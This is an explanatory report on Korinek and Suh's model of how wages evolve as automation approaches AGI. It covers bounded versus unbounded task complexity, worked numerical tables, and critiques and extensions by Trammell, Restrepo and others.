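# Bounded and unbounded task complexity in Korinek and Suh's model of wages under AGI

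## What does the model assume about work, and what sets the wage?

Economists who study automation often describe production as a collection of tasks that people or machines perform, and ask what happens to pay as machines perform more of them. The end point of that process is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform every task humans can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how output and wages change on the way to AGI, and in particular whether wages rise or collapse. They find that this depends on whether the tasks humans can do have a maximum complexity, and on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment.

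Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. Donghyun Suh was finishing a doctorate there when the paper came out, according to the university's page *Donghyun Suh*. The paper dates from March 2024, and the Darden School of Business's page *Anton Korinek* still lists it under that date, so the equations and parameter values quoted in this report come from the March 2024 text. The National Bureau of Economic Research's working paper version has a slightly different abstract. In it, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, while in the March 2024 text the condition is that the distribution of tasks has a thick enough tail of very complex ones. If machine capabilities grow at a steady rate, the two conditions are equivalent.

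### Atomistic tasks

Korinek and Suh assume that all human work breaks down into small, unchanging pieces, which they call atomistic tasks. These are much finer than the entries in O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks. For example, one O\*NET entry for economists is teaching economic theory. In Korinek and Suh's account, this includes recalling the theories, preparing slides, producing speech, decoding and answering students' questions, grading problem sets, and reading students' faces to judge how much the class has understood. Each piece draws on basic functions of the brain, which Korinek and Suh treat as a form of computation.

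The model depends heavily on the assumption that the set of atomistic tasks does not change. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), innovators counteract automation by creating new tasks for people, and under some conditions the two kinds of innovation keep pace with each other. Korinek and Suh accept that new jobs appear, but hold that these jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which involves deciding what output one wants, writing a prompt, reading and judging the result, and choosing whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. The example is persuasive, but it is not systematic evidence, and anyone who thinks that new work requires abilities nobody used before has a reason to reject the assumption and the model built on it.

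The assumption also does not carry over to coarser data. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks the size of reviewing a contract, and at that level it allows for new labor tasks to appear as AI automates old ones.

### Complexity and the automation index

Atomistic tasks differ in complexity, meaning how hard they are to automate. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure this by compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations a machine needs to perform the task. The resulting ranking often differs from human intuition. A machine can add two numbers in one operation, while a human brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a lot of computation.

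The automation index, I, is the greatest task complexity that machines can handle at a given time. It grows exponentially, I = I₀e^(gt), at a rate g set outside the model, so wages and investment don't affect it. Korinek and Suh justify the exponential form by Moore's law (chip performance doubles about every two years) and by the compute used to train leading AI systems, which had doubled roughly every six months over the preceding decade. The training figure doesn't closely match the model, because their definition of complexity concerns the compute needed to perform a task, not to train the system that performs it.

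The automated share, Φ, is the fraction of all tasks that lie below the index. How Φ changes as the index grows depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity, and Korinek and Suh consider two cases. In the bounded case, human tasks have a maximum complexity. The index passes it after a finite time, and Φ reaches 1, which is full automation and the paper's definition of AGI. In the unbounded case, there is no maximum, so the share left to people keeps shrinking but some tasks always remain. Korinek (2023) had already asked in a September slide presentation whether the capabilities of human brains are infinite or bounded. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) set out the two views side by side for a policy audience that December. The distinction does not affect the wage at any one moment, because only the current value of Φ enters the formulas.

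### From tasks to output

Labor can do every task. Capital, which at this stage lumps together machines, buildings and computers, can do only the tasks below the index. If y(i) is the amount of task i that the economy performs, with k(i) units of capital and ℓ(i) units of labor, then

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) for tasks below I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) for the rest.

Within an automated task, people and machines are interchangeable one for one, and a "unit" of capital is the amount that does the work of one unit of labor. A task's complexity determines whether a machine can do it, but not how much capital it takes once it is automatable. This is odd in a model that measures complexity by compute, since one would expect the most demanding tasks to still require the most capital.

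Output Y combines all the tasks:

Y = A · [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the general level of productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily producers replace one task with another when relative prices change. At σ = 0.5, if one task's price rises 10 percent relative to another's, producers use only about 5 percent less of it relative to the other, so they spend relatively more on it. Korinek and Suh assume σ is below 1, which makes tasks gross complements, meaning that they substitute poorly for one another. For example, grading more problem sets does not make up for a missing lecture. Scarce tasks therefore limit output.

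Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.5 in their numerical work and call this value standard, but the evidence for it is weaker than that word suggests. Korinek and colleagues use the same value in 2026 and trace it to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They also note that published estimates fall both below and above 1. None of these estimates measures substitution between units of work as small as atomistic tasks.

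For simplicity, the model also assumes that one representative household owns all the labor and capital, that markets are perfectly competitive, and that there is no unemployment. Labor and capital each earn their marginal product, which is the output that one more unit adds.

Much of this structure is older than the paper. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modeled innovations that reduce the need for labor and raise the need for capital. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, summarized two main results of that model. Firms adopt the machines only where wages are high enough, and automation raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks because people there work with more capital. They also identified a shortcoming, which is that labor's share of income goes to zero in the long run, contradicting the historical record. They fixed this by adding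 a steady flow of new labor tasks. Korinek and Suh instead keep the set of tasks fixed and focus on the approach to full automation, which earlier work had mostly avoided.

### When labor stops being scarce

Suppose machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and firms put people only on the tasks that machines cannot do. The automated tasks all enter production in the same way, so firms spread the capital stock K evenly over them, which gives each one K/Φ units. Likewise each of the remaining tasks gets L/(1−Φ) units of labor. Output becomes

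Y = A · [ K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Taking the marginal product of each factor and dividing the wage w by the return on capital R gives a simple ratio:

w/R = [ (K/Φ) ÷ (L/(1−Φ)) ]^(1/σ).

A unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital exactly when each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor, that is, when K/L > Φ/(1−Φ). The economy is then in the labor-scarce region, which Korinek and Suh identify with the past two centuries.

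If Φ rises while K and L stay fixed, capital is spread over more tasks and labor over fewer, so capital per task falls and labor per task rises. The two amounts are equal when Φ = K/(K+L).

Beyond that point, in the labor-abundant region, keeping every worker on human-only tasks would be wasteful because those tasks would get more input than the automated ones. Firms therefore move some workers to automated tasks, alongside machines, until every task gets the same input, K + L (the total mass of tasks is 1). Output is then A(K + L). One more worker or unit of capital adds A to output, so w = R = A.

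People in the labor-abundant region may still do tasks that no machine can do, and with σ below 1, output would fall to zero if they all stopped. They earn no premium because there are more workers than can be usefully employed on human-only tasks, so the marginal worker does a task that a machine could do just as well. This holds even if tasks are very strong complements, because the boundary of the region depends only on the ratio of capital to labor and on the automated share, not on σ.

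*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a related result under much weaker assumptions about production. It starts from a general production function with constant returns to scale and assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that compute grows without limit. In the long run, output again becomes a sum of compute and labor, and a worker earns at most the value of the compute that would replicate the work. The collapse to a machine-equivalent wage therefore does not depend on Korinek and Suh's particular formula. But Restrepo lets tasks differ in how much compute they take, so people whose work takes more compute to replicate can earn more, whereas Korinek and Suh's one-for-one rule gives everyone the same wage, A.

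### Why the wage rises first and falls later

In the labor-scarce region the wage is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · [ Y(1−Φ)/L ]^(1/σ).

Automation moves the two terms in the bracket in opposite directions. It raises output Y by shifting a task from scarce labor to more plentiful capital. This productivity effect raises the wage because the remaining human tasks are worth more in a richer economy. Automation also reduces 1−Φ, the share of tasks left to people. This displacement effect lowers the wage because the same workers share fewer tasks, which makes each additional hour of work on them less valuable.

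At the start of automation, the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect, and with σ = 0.5 the first percentage point of automation raises the wage by about 2 percent. The productivity effect depends on the gap between capital per automated task and labor per human task, which closes at the boundary of the labor-abundant region. The displacement effect keeps growing, because losing one percentage point of tasks matters more when people have fewer tasks left. The two effects cancel somewhere before the boundary, and from there on automation lowers the wage. The return on capital rises throughout.

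### A worked example with capital held fixed

Korinek and Suh's numerical parameters are A = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and L = 1, with an initial capital stock of 4.6 and an initial automated share of 0.608. With these values the formulas shrink to

Y = 0.5 ÷ [ Φ²/4.6 + (1−Φ)² ] and w = 2 · [ Y(1−Φ) ]².

The figures in the table come from putting the parameters into the paper's equations and holding capital at 4.6. The paper does not report them.

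| Automated share Φ | Capital per automated task | Labor per human-only task | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 18.40 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.004 | 98% |
| 0.577 | 7.97 | 2.36 | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.12 | 71% |
| 0.608 | 7.57 | 2.55 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 0.75 | 6.13 | 4.00 | 2.71 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 34% |
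| 0.821 | 5.60 | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage peaks at 1.42 when machines can do 57.7 percent of tasks. It falls to 0.92 at 75 percent and stays at 0.50 from 82.1 percent onward. Workers earn the same 0.50 in the first row, where they have no machines. As the share of tasks machines can do rises from the starting point of 60.8 percent to the boundary at 82.1 percent, output grows by 31 percent while the wage falls by 64 percent. The representative household is better off over this stretch because it also owns the capital, but a person who lives on wages alone is worse off.

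The starting point lies slightly past the peak. At Φ = 0.608, a further percentage point of automation adds about 4.4 percent to the wage through productivity and subtracts about 5.1 percent through displacement. At Φ = 0.75, the figures are 1.9 and 8.0 percent. Korinek and Suh chose 0.608, together with the capital stock, so that labor would start with 66 percent of income. It is not an estimate of how much work machines do, so the result does not show that real economies have passed their peak.

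With more capital and stronger complementarity, the wage bill rises higher and for longer, but then falls more abruptly. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labor and σ = 0.2, it climbs steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. It then drops by about 85 percent as that share rises from 83 percent to the boundary at 10/11, or about 91 percent.

Holding capital at 4.6 is artificial, because the return on capital more than doubles between Φ = 0.608 and Φ = 0.75, which is a strong reason to build more. More capital raises the wage as long as labor is scarce. By the same equations, a capital stock of about 6.5 would keep the wage at 1.40 when the automated share reaches 0.75. With unlimited capital, the wage at that share would approach 8.

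## What happens to wages if human tasks have a complexity ceiling?

More capital can hold wages up while some tasks still need people. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse no matter how much people save.

### Why saving cannot prevent the collapse

In Proposition 5, Korinek and Suh derive the lowest and highest possible wages for each automated share. The wage is lowest if nobody adds to the initial capital stock, and highest if the stock jumps at once to the largest amount a household would want to hold. Households in the model save until the annual return on a unit of capital falls to 14 percent, the sum of depreciation (10 percent) and the premium people require for waiting (4 percent).

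The table shows both limits. The figures come from putting the paper's parameters into its equations.

| Automated share Φ | Lowest possible wage | Highest possible wage | Capital needed for the highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.91 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,908 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |

The highest possible wage rises without limit as Φ approaches 1, because the last few human tasks become extremely valuable in an economy with enough capital to do everything else. At Φ = 1, this maximum drops to A = 0.50, because adding capital no longer changes what a worker adds to output. The lowest and highest possible wages are then equal, so saving no longer affects the wage.

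The collapse also comes before full automation if the automated share of tasks, Φ, rises smoothly to 1. Labor stays scarce only if the economy has more than Φ/(1−Φ) units of capital per unit of labor, which is 99 units when machines can do 99 percent of tasks and 999 when they can do 99.9 percent. This requirement grows without limit as Φ approaches 1, but people can build only a finite amount of capital by any given date.

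### Full automation in 20 years or in five

Korinek and Suh simulate this case with two timelines to AGI, 20 years and five years. They took the range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In December 2023, Korinek gave each timeline a probability of more than 10 percent. The share of tasks left to people falls in a straight line from 39.2 percent to zero, by about 2 percentage points a year on the 20-year timeline and 8 on the five-year one.

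On the 20-year timeline, wages grow slightly at first. Labor's share of income starts to fall rapidly after year 14, and wages collapse before year 20. On the five-year timeline, wages collapse after about three years, when machines can do roughly 84 percent of tasks. If the capital stock had stayed at its starting level, labor would have stopped being scarce after 10.9 years on the 20-year timeline and after 2.7 years on the five-year timeline. Investment therefore delays the collapse by several years on the 20-year timeline but only by months on the five-year one.

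After the collapse, growth settles at 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the business-as-usual simulation. Each unit of capital now returns A, or 50 percent a year. Subtracting depreciation and the rate at which households discount the future leaves 36 percent. Dividing that by 2, a parameter for how strongly households prefer steady consumption, gives the 18 percent growth rate.

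The model assumes no unemployment, so people still have jobs, but their wage stagnates at 0.50 while output grows rapidly. Labor's share of income is L/(K + L), or 9 percent with ten units of capital per unit of labor and 1 percent with 99. With capital growing at 18 percent a year, the share halves about every four years and tends to zero.

### How far wages fall

The model implies a collapse to A, but how large a fall that is depends on where wages start. With σ = 0.5, the formulas for the wage and the labor share combine into

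starting wage = A × (labor share)² / (1−Φ₀)²,

where Φ₀ is the share of tasks that machines can do at the start. At a labor share of 66 percent and the paper's Φ₀ of 0.608, the fall is just under 65 percent (64 percent with the paper's exact parameters, which give a labor share of 65.7 percent). At a Φ₀ of 0.5 it is about 43 percent. At 0.34 wages don't fall at all, because a unit of labor already earns no more than a unit of capital.

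Korinek and Suh's Φ₀ is a fitted value rather than a measurement, and it depends on A as well as on the labor share, because the return on capital obeys a matching formula, R = A × (capital share)² / Φ₀². If the starting return stays at its calibrated value of about 16 percent a year, each Φ₀ goes with a different A, and so with a different growth rate after full automation:

| Φ₀ | A | Fall in the wage | Growth after full automation |
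|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 0.50 | 65% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 43% | 10% |
| 0.34 | 0.16 | none | 1% |

In the model, a large fall in wages occurs alongside very fast growth. A forecaster who lowers A because 18 percent growth seems implausible should also expect wages to fall less.

### Trammell's objection

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist who wrote a survey on AI and growth with Korinek, argues that theory cannot determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages, or by how much. He accepts that it would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labor's share of it. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall. If capital and labor become perfect substitutes, each worker adds a fixed amount B to output and earns B. Trammell holds that the size of B cannot be derived from first principles, and he calls Korinek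 and Suh's calculation of a low wage "misguided".

As Trammell describes it, the calculation starts from a production function with two free parameters, one for how well capital and labor substitute for each other and one for their relative importance. Korinek and Suh fit both to today's economy, then raise the first until substitution is perfect while holding the second fixed. Trammell objects that they could just as well have held some other combination of the parameters fixed and gotten an arbitrarily different wage, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice.

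The March 2024 text contains no such calculation. Its AGI simulations keep σ at 0.5, and labor and capital become interchangeable because the automated share rises. Trammell cites the paper by year without naming a version, but the specific criticism does not apply to this one. The general problem remains, because the predicted fall in wages still depends on what one holds fixed when changing σ. If σ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the fall grows from 65 to 93 percent with Φ₀ held at 0.608, but shrinks to about 52 percent with A and the starting return on capital held fixed instead. At a σ of 0.2, the two methods give falls of 48 and 86 percent, respectively. Today's data do not show which method is right.

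Trammell also gives an example in which full automation leaves wages high. Before automation, workers use equipment, and capital earns a constant share α of income. Then robots arrive that can replace workers completely, and firms divide their capital between robots and equipment. If a robot takes c units of capital to build, the wage settles at

B = (αc)^α × (1−α)^(1−α).

The more capital a robot takes, the higher the wage. With a capital share of one third, Trammell's equations imply that wages end up higher than before if a robot takes more than twice as much capital as the average worker uses today. Wages double if it takes 16 times as much and halve if it takes a quarter as much.

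The wage gains in this example depend on robots initially costing more to use than the workers they would replace. At today's prices, this is true of a robot that requires more than twice a worker's capital. Firms therefore add ordinary equipment first, which raises wages, and build robots only once wages have risen to match their cost. If robots are cheaper than workers from the start, wages in this example fall.

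Korinek and Suh's low wage depends on the assumption that labor can do every task as well as capital, unit for unit. The wage after full automation therefore equals what people would earn with no machines. In Trammell's example, people cannot do the equipment's job, so they would produce nothing without capital, and the robots that replace them need equipment too. His example seems closer to real production, since no number of people can do the work of a chip factory's machines by hand.

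Wages can rise or fall in Trammell's other cases. If capital can produce everything alone but still complements labor a little, more capital raises wages even as the labor share shrinks. If some uses of capital need no workers, and technology improves mainly in those uses, firms move capital away from the tools people use. Wages can then fall toward zero, which would be worse than the collapse Korinek and Suh describe.

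### What if machines also do the research?

So far A has stayed constant, which is hard to reconcile with full automation. If machines can do every task that people can, they can also do research, and research raises A. In an extension of the model, Korinek and Suh treat research as a set of tasks with its own distribution of complexity. Machines can do a share Γ of these tasks, and a separate group of researchers does the rest. Proposition 11 states that technology, output and wages all go to infinity in finite time once

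Γ / [(1−Φ)(1−θ)] > 1,

where θ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If they neither help nor hinder (θ = 0), the condition is simply that Γ and Φ add up to more than 1. For example, with machines able to do 90 percent of production tasks, they would need to do just over 10 percent of research tasks. The explosion occurs because output pays for more capital, capital produces more research, and research raises output again. Wages follow because a worker always earns at least A.

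Korinek and Suh simplify the proof by assuming a constant savings rate, no depreciation and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between production tasks. At that elasticity, human tasks limit output less than when tasks are gross complements. They also simulate the economy with gross complements and optimal saving, and output still explodes shortly after year ten. They do not expect infinite output in reality, because they think scarce physical resources would eventually limit both production and research.

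Wages can recover without explosive growth. To undo the fall from 1.40 to 0.50, A has to rise by a factor of 2.8, which takes about 52 years if A grows at 2 percent a year and about 11 years at 10 percent. The prediction that wages stagnate at a low level therefore applies to a world in which machines do all the work but technology stands still. Even if wages recover, labor's share of income falls, and people without capital have to get through the years of low wages first.

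### Restrepo's chapter and its verdict on average wages

Restrepo also finds that the labor share goes to zero. His model ties a person's pay to the cost of the compute needed to replace them, measured by the most compute-intensive task they can do. By his figures, the brains of all living people together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations per second, while the economy's computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

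Some work may stay human even then. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality and the arts as examples. Society may prefer to use its compute elsewhere and leave such work to people. But this wouldn't be a source of rising wages, because firms would automate the work if its pay rose above the cost of the compute that could do it.

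Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. A superhuman team of AI therapists, available at any hour, might win over patients who prefer a person. In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works in every case. People watch athletes partly because they value human struggle, which compute can't supply. Thompson et al. add that this may not matter much for growth, since output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks.

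Restrepo sounds much more optimistic about average wages than Korinek and Suh. He proves in Proposition 6 that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. He argues that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before. An efficient economy gains nothing from such a move, so the workers must already earn at least what they would produce there.

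The result requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and no scarce resource besides compute and human skill. Its baseline is an economy with no compute and no automation. Korinek and Suh's model satisfies the same inequality, because the wage is A both with no automation and with full automation. The two results are compatible, and both allow a large fall from today's wages.

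The argument that workers could protect their wages by recreating an earlier economy fails if that economy was already partly automated, because they would need its machines. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, one unit of labor and 4.6 units of capital produce 2.14 units of output, but after full automation that capital alone would earn 2.30 elsewhere. The recreated economy would make a loss before it paid any wages, so the option of moving there doesn't guarantee workers any income.

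Thompson and colleagues likewise reply that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question the assumption of constant returns, because materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth, and warn that owners of AI systems could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

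In Restrepo's model, the path of wages during the transition depends on what holds automation back. If the methods exist but compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Total wages may then jump up or down, and each group of workers takes a pay cut when the last of its tasks is automated. Korinek and Suh's economy follows the second pattern while labor is scarce, because a machine is always cheaper than a worker on any task it can do. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and capabilities to limit others. They also think adoption could take a long time, because many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people.

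## Is the absence of a ceiling enough to keep wages rising?

If task complexity has no maximum, people always keep some tasks, but their wages can still collapse. As the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, the capital per worker needed to keep labor scarce rises without limit. Whether wages collapse depends on whether capital per worker grows as fast as this requirement.

### A race between two growth rates

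Korinek and Suh model the unbounded case with a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for quantities with a long tail, such as top incomes. The share of tasks more complex than i is i^(−λ), so a small λ means a thick tail of very complex tasks. If the automation index grows at rate g, the share of tasks left to humans shrinks at the rate λg. Suppose the index doubles every six months, as training compute did. If λg is 1 percent a year, machines take over only about 0.5 percent of the remaining human tasks with each doubling.

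Wages depend on λ and g only through their product, so slow automation (a low g) and a thick tail (a low λ), the conditions in the paper's two abstracts, have the same effect. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted the slow-automation wording in March 2024, so that wording is not a later correction.

Proposition 7 compares λg with the fastest rate at which capital can grow in the long run. With the paper's parameters this is 18 percent a year, the same as the growth rate after full automation. There are three outcomes:

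- If λg is at most 9 percent, wages grow at λg/(1−σ), or twice λg.
- If λg is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at (18% − λg)/σ, or twice the gap between 18 percent and λg.
- If λg is above 18 percent, wages collapse to A.

The figures below come from putting the parameters into these formulas and into the appendix's expression for the labor share.

| λg per year | Human share of tasks halves every | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth | Long-run labor share |
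|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 8 years | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 6 years | 12% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | none | 18% | 0% |

At 1 percent, the pace of automation limits growth. Capital is plentiful, and each newly automated task gives it another use, so faster automation would raise wages faster.

At 12 percent, capital limits growth. Output grows at 18 percent however quickly machines improve, while wages grow at only 12 percent, so labor's share of income halves about every 12 years. Proposition 7 in the March 2024 text wrongly gives the limit of the labor share in this range as one. The proof in the appendix implies that the limit is zero, as it must be if wages grow more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh's page at the National Bureau of Economic Research lists no later revision.

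At 20 percent, the required amount of capital per worker grows faster than capital does, and labor eventually stops being scarce. The proposition establishes where wages end up but not when, and the decline can take decades. If households saved at the long-run rate from the start, the wage would rise from 1.40 to about 1.48 within three years and then fall to 0.50 over roughly three decades.

### How much people save

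To prove the proposition, Korinek and Suh fix the savings rate at its long-run value, 56 percent of output in this calibration. Replacing worn-out capital in the starting economy takes only about 21 percent of output. If people saved a quarter of output regardless of the return, capital could grow at only 2.5 percent a year (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10), and wages would collapse at any λg above that rate.

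The 18 percent limit also depends on A. If A is 0.34, the value corresponding to machines already doing half of all tasks, the limit is 10 percent and wage growth peaks at a λg of 5 percent. A forecaster who doubts that an automated economy would grow 18 percent a year should therefore expect wages to collapse at a slower pace of automation.

Fixing the savings rate is also a problem when automation is slow, because it overstates the labor share. Households would save 56 percent of output if capital earned 50 percent a year, but when λg is 1 percent and growth is 2 percent, the model's rule for saving implies a return of only 18 percent. At that return, households save about 40 percent of output, and the labor share settles at about 40 percent instead of 57. Wages still grow at 2 percent.

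### Business as usual and a burst of automation

In the business-as-usual simulation, λg is 1 percent and households choose how much to save. Output grows at about 2 percent a year, wages rise almost as fast, and the labor share declines slightly. Korinek and Suh point out that this resembles the past century in advanced countries. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, though, because A stays constant, so automation has to account for all growth, and the 2 percent follows directly from the choice of λg and σ.

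Another simulation mixes the bounded and unbounded distributions. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains unautomated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do on the five-year timeline to AGI. Around year nine, the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages begin to recover.

The recovery is possible because the capital requirement nearly stops rising after the burst. If people kept 5 percent of tasks, labor would become scarce again at 19 units of capital per worker. An economy that had five units when wages collapsed would take about six years to reach that level. With more capital, the wage could eventually reach about 49, or 35 times its starting level, because the tasks left to people would be very valuable. Workers would benefit greatly if they could get through the years of low wages before the recovery.

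The simulation assumes that firms can move existing capital to newly automated tasks at once. In an extension, Korinek and Suh drop this assumption and treat compute as capital that is useful only for the new tasks. None of this compute exists when the burst arrives, so people continue to do the work. As firms add compute, wages fall. Once compute has replaced people in all of the new tasks, further compute raises wages, because it increases the output of those tasks that can be combined with human work. A shortage of compute can therefore make the fall in wages more gradual.

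### A scarce natural resource

Without a ceiling, wages keep rising only if capital can keep growing. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 10 removes this possibility by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. If the combined output of all tasks is X, the economy now produces

Y = A · X^α · M^(1−α),

where M is the amount of the resource and 1−α is its share of income. Each additional unit of capital has less of the resource to work with, so its return falls as capital accumulates. Households stop adding capital when the return reaches 14 percent. The capital stock then has a maximum, but the amount needed to keep labor scarce does not. Wages collapse however thick the tail is.

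Wages also fall further, to 0.14 instead of 0.50. Better technology no longer raises the wage in the long run, because households build more capital until its return falls back to 14 percent and the wage falls back to 0.14.

Korinek and Suh simulate this with a resource share of 10 percent and steady automation, as in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. These dates do not fit the parameters of the main simulations. At a λg of 1 percent, machines could do only about 70 percent of tasks by year 25, and labor would stop being scarce by then only if capital had fallen to half its starting level. With capital unchanged at 4.6 units, labor would stay scarce for 79 years. The simulation seems to use other values that the paper does not state, so the dates are not a forecast.

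Natural resources may also matter less than the proposition suggests. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so a hard limit on growth is unlikely in the foreseeable future. With a resource share of 5 percent and steadily improving technology, output in their model grows 20 times as fast as technology does. This answers the worry about stagnating output but not the one about wages, because in Korinek and Suh's version a worker would still earn only the return on a unit of capital. Faster growth would raise the level of that return but would not make it keep rising.

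### When workers differ in skill

In the baseline model, all workers have the same abilities. In another extension, they differ in skill level, which is the complexity of the hardest task a worker can do. Once the automation index passes a worker's skill level, machines can do everything that worker can. Workers overtaken by machines count as additional capital, and the remaining workers all earn the same wage.

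If skill has no maximum, an ever smaller group of workers can earn wages that rise without limit, while the wages of nearly everyone else collapse. If even the most skilled person has a limit, labor eventually stops being scarce, even though task complexity has no ceiling.

Korinek and Suh put the wage of overtaken workers at A, but by their equations these workers should earn the return on capital, which is below A as long as other people's labor is scarce. Suppose machines can do 75 percent of tasks and have overtaken half the workforce, with the capital stock at 4.6. Each worker in the skilled half then earns 2.26, and each worker in the other half earns 0.20. If all workers had the same skills, each would earn 0.92. So when skills differ, the average wage can rise while many people earn less than the low wage of the baseline model.

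### Keeping tasks human by choice

A society could also create its own tail of human tasks by refusing to automate certain work. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They acknowledge that the refusal may not last. If machines became demonstrably fairer judges than people, leaving decisions to people would be hard to justify.

Proposition 12 gives the pace at which a government should allow automation if it wants wages to grow as quickly as possible. That pace is the peak in Proposition 7, a λg of 9 percent. When Korinek and Suh apply this to the 20-year timeline to AGI, the government doesn't need to intervene until about year 14, when machines can do roughly 88 percent of tasks. From then on it holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

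The slowdown reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had. Its growth approaches 18 percent only gradually, so it falls ever further behind the fully automated economy. When λg is 9 percent, labor's share of income still drifts toward zero. Since wages can't exceed total output, workers would eventually be better off under full automation if its owners were taxed and workers received a small part of the proceeds, provided that the tax did not slow growth much. The case for a slowdown is stronger if workers can't count on such transfers.

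Consumers might keep some work human without any government policy. Trammell examines this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a simple example, in which a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Human services can add at most a tenth as much satisfaction as machine-made goods. Yet with L fixed at 1, labor's share of spending rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction, while human services remain scarce.

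Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero. The example holds the range of machine-made goods fixed, but a high price for human services would reward anyone who invented an alternative. He compares human services to Coca-Cola Original, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as competitors introduced new drinks. Human services also take up time that customers could spend on machine-made entertainment, and customers give up more as that entertainment improves. He grants that people may always prefer to watch human athletes, but the history of other products makes it seem unlikely that a preference for people would last despite enormous spending on substitutes.

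### High wages as a reason to automate

In real economies, high wages also give firms a reason to develop machines for ordinary work. In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation index grows at the same rate whether a worker costs 1 or 1,000. Lydia Nottingham credits this objection to Trammell in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, a blog post about the paper's scenarios. Nottingham had hoped that people could keep their share of income by learning ever more complex tasks, but concluded that their wages would then encourage firms to automate those tasks too.

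Trammell states the argument in a footnote about steering technology to benefit workers, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If the economy keeps growing and labor keeps a positive share of income, wages must grow without limit. If machines that fully replace people can be built at some price, building them then eventually becomes profitable, so steady growth with a stable labor share creates the conditions for its own end.

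Working with Trammell, Korinek makes this objection to his own earlier assumption precise. They use the model of robots and equipment that Trammell also uses for wages after full automation. Robots have a fixed cost and never improve. With a capital share of one third, firms start to build them once the average worker's equipment is worth half as much as a robot. If a robot costs 100 times as much as that equipment today, and equipment per worker grows at 2 percent a year, firms start building robots after about 196 years. A robot ten times as expensive would delay this by only another 115 years.

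The strength of this objection depends on what "at some price" means. If complexity measures what is technically possible, the premise fails in the unbounded case, because at any given time no machine can do every human task. But Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by compute. A machine could then do any particular task if someone paid for enough compute, and a higher wage would justify paying for more.

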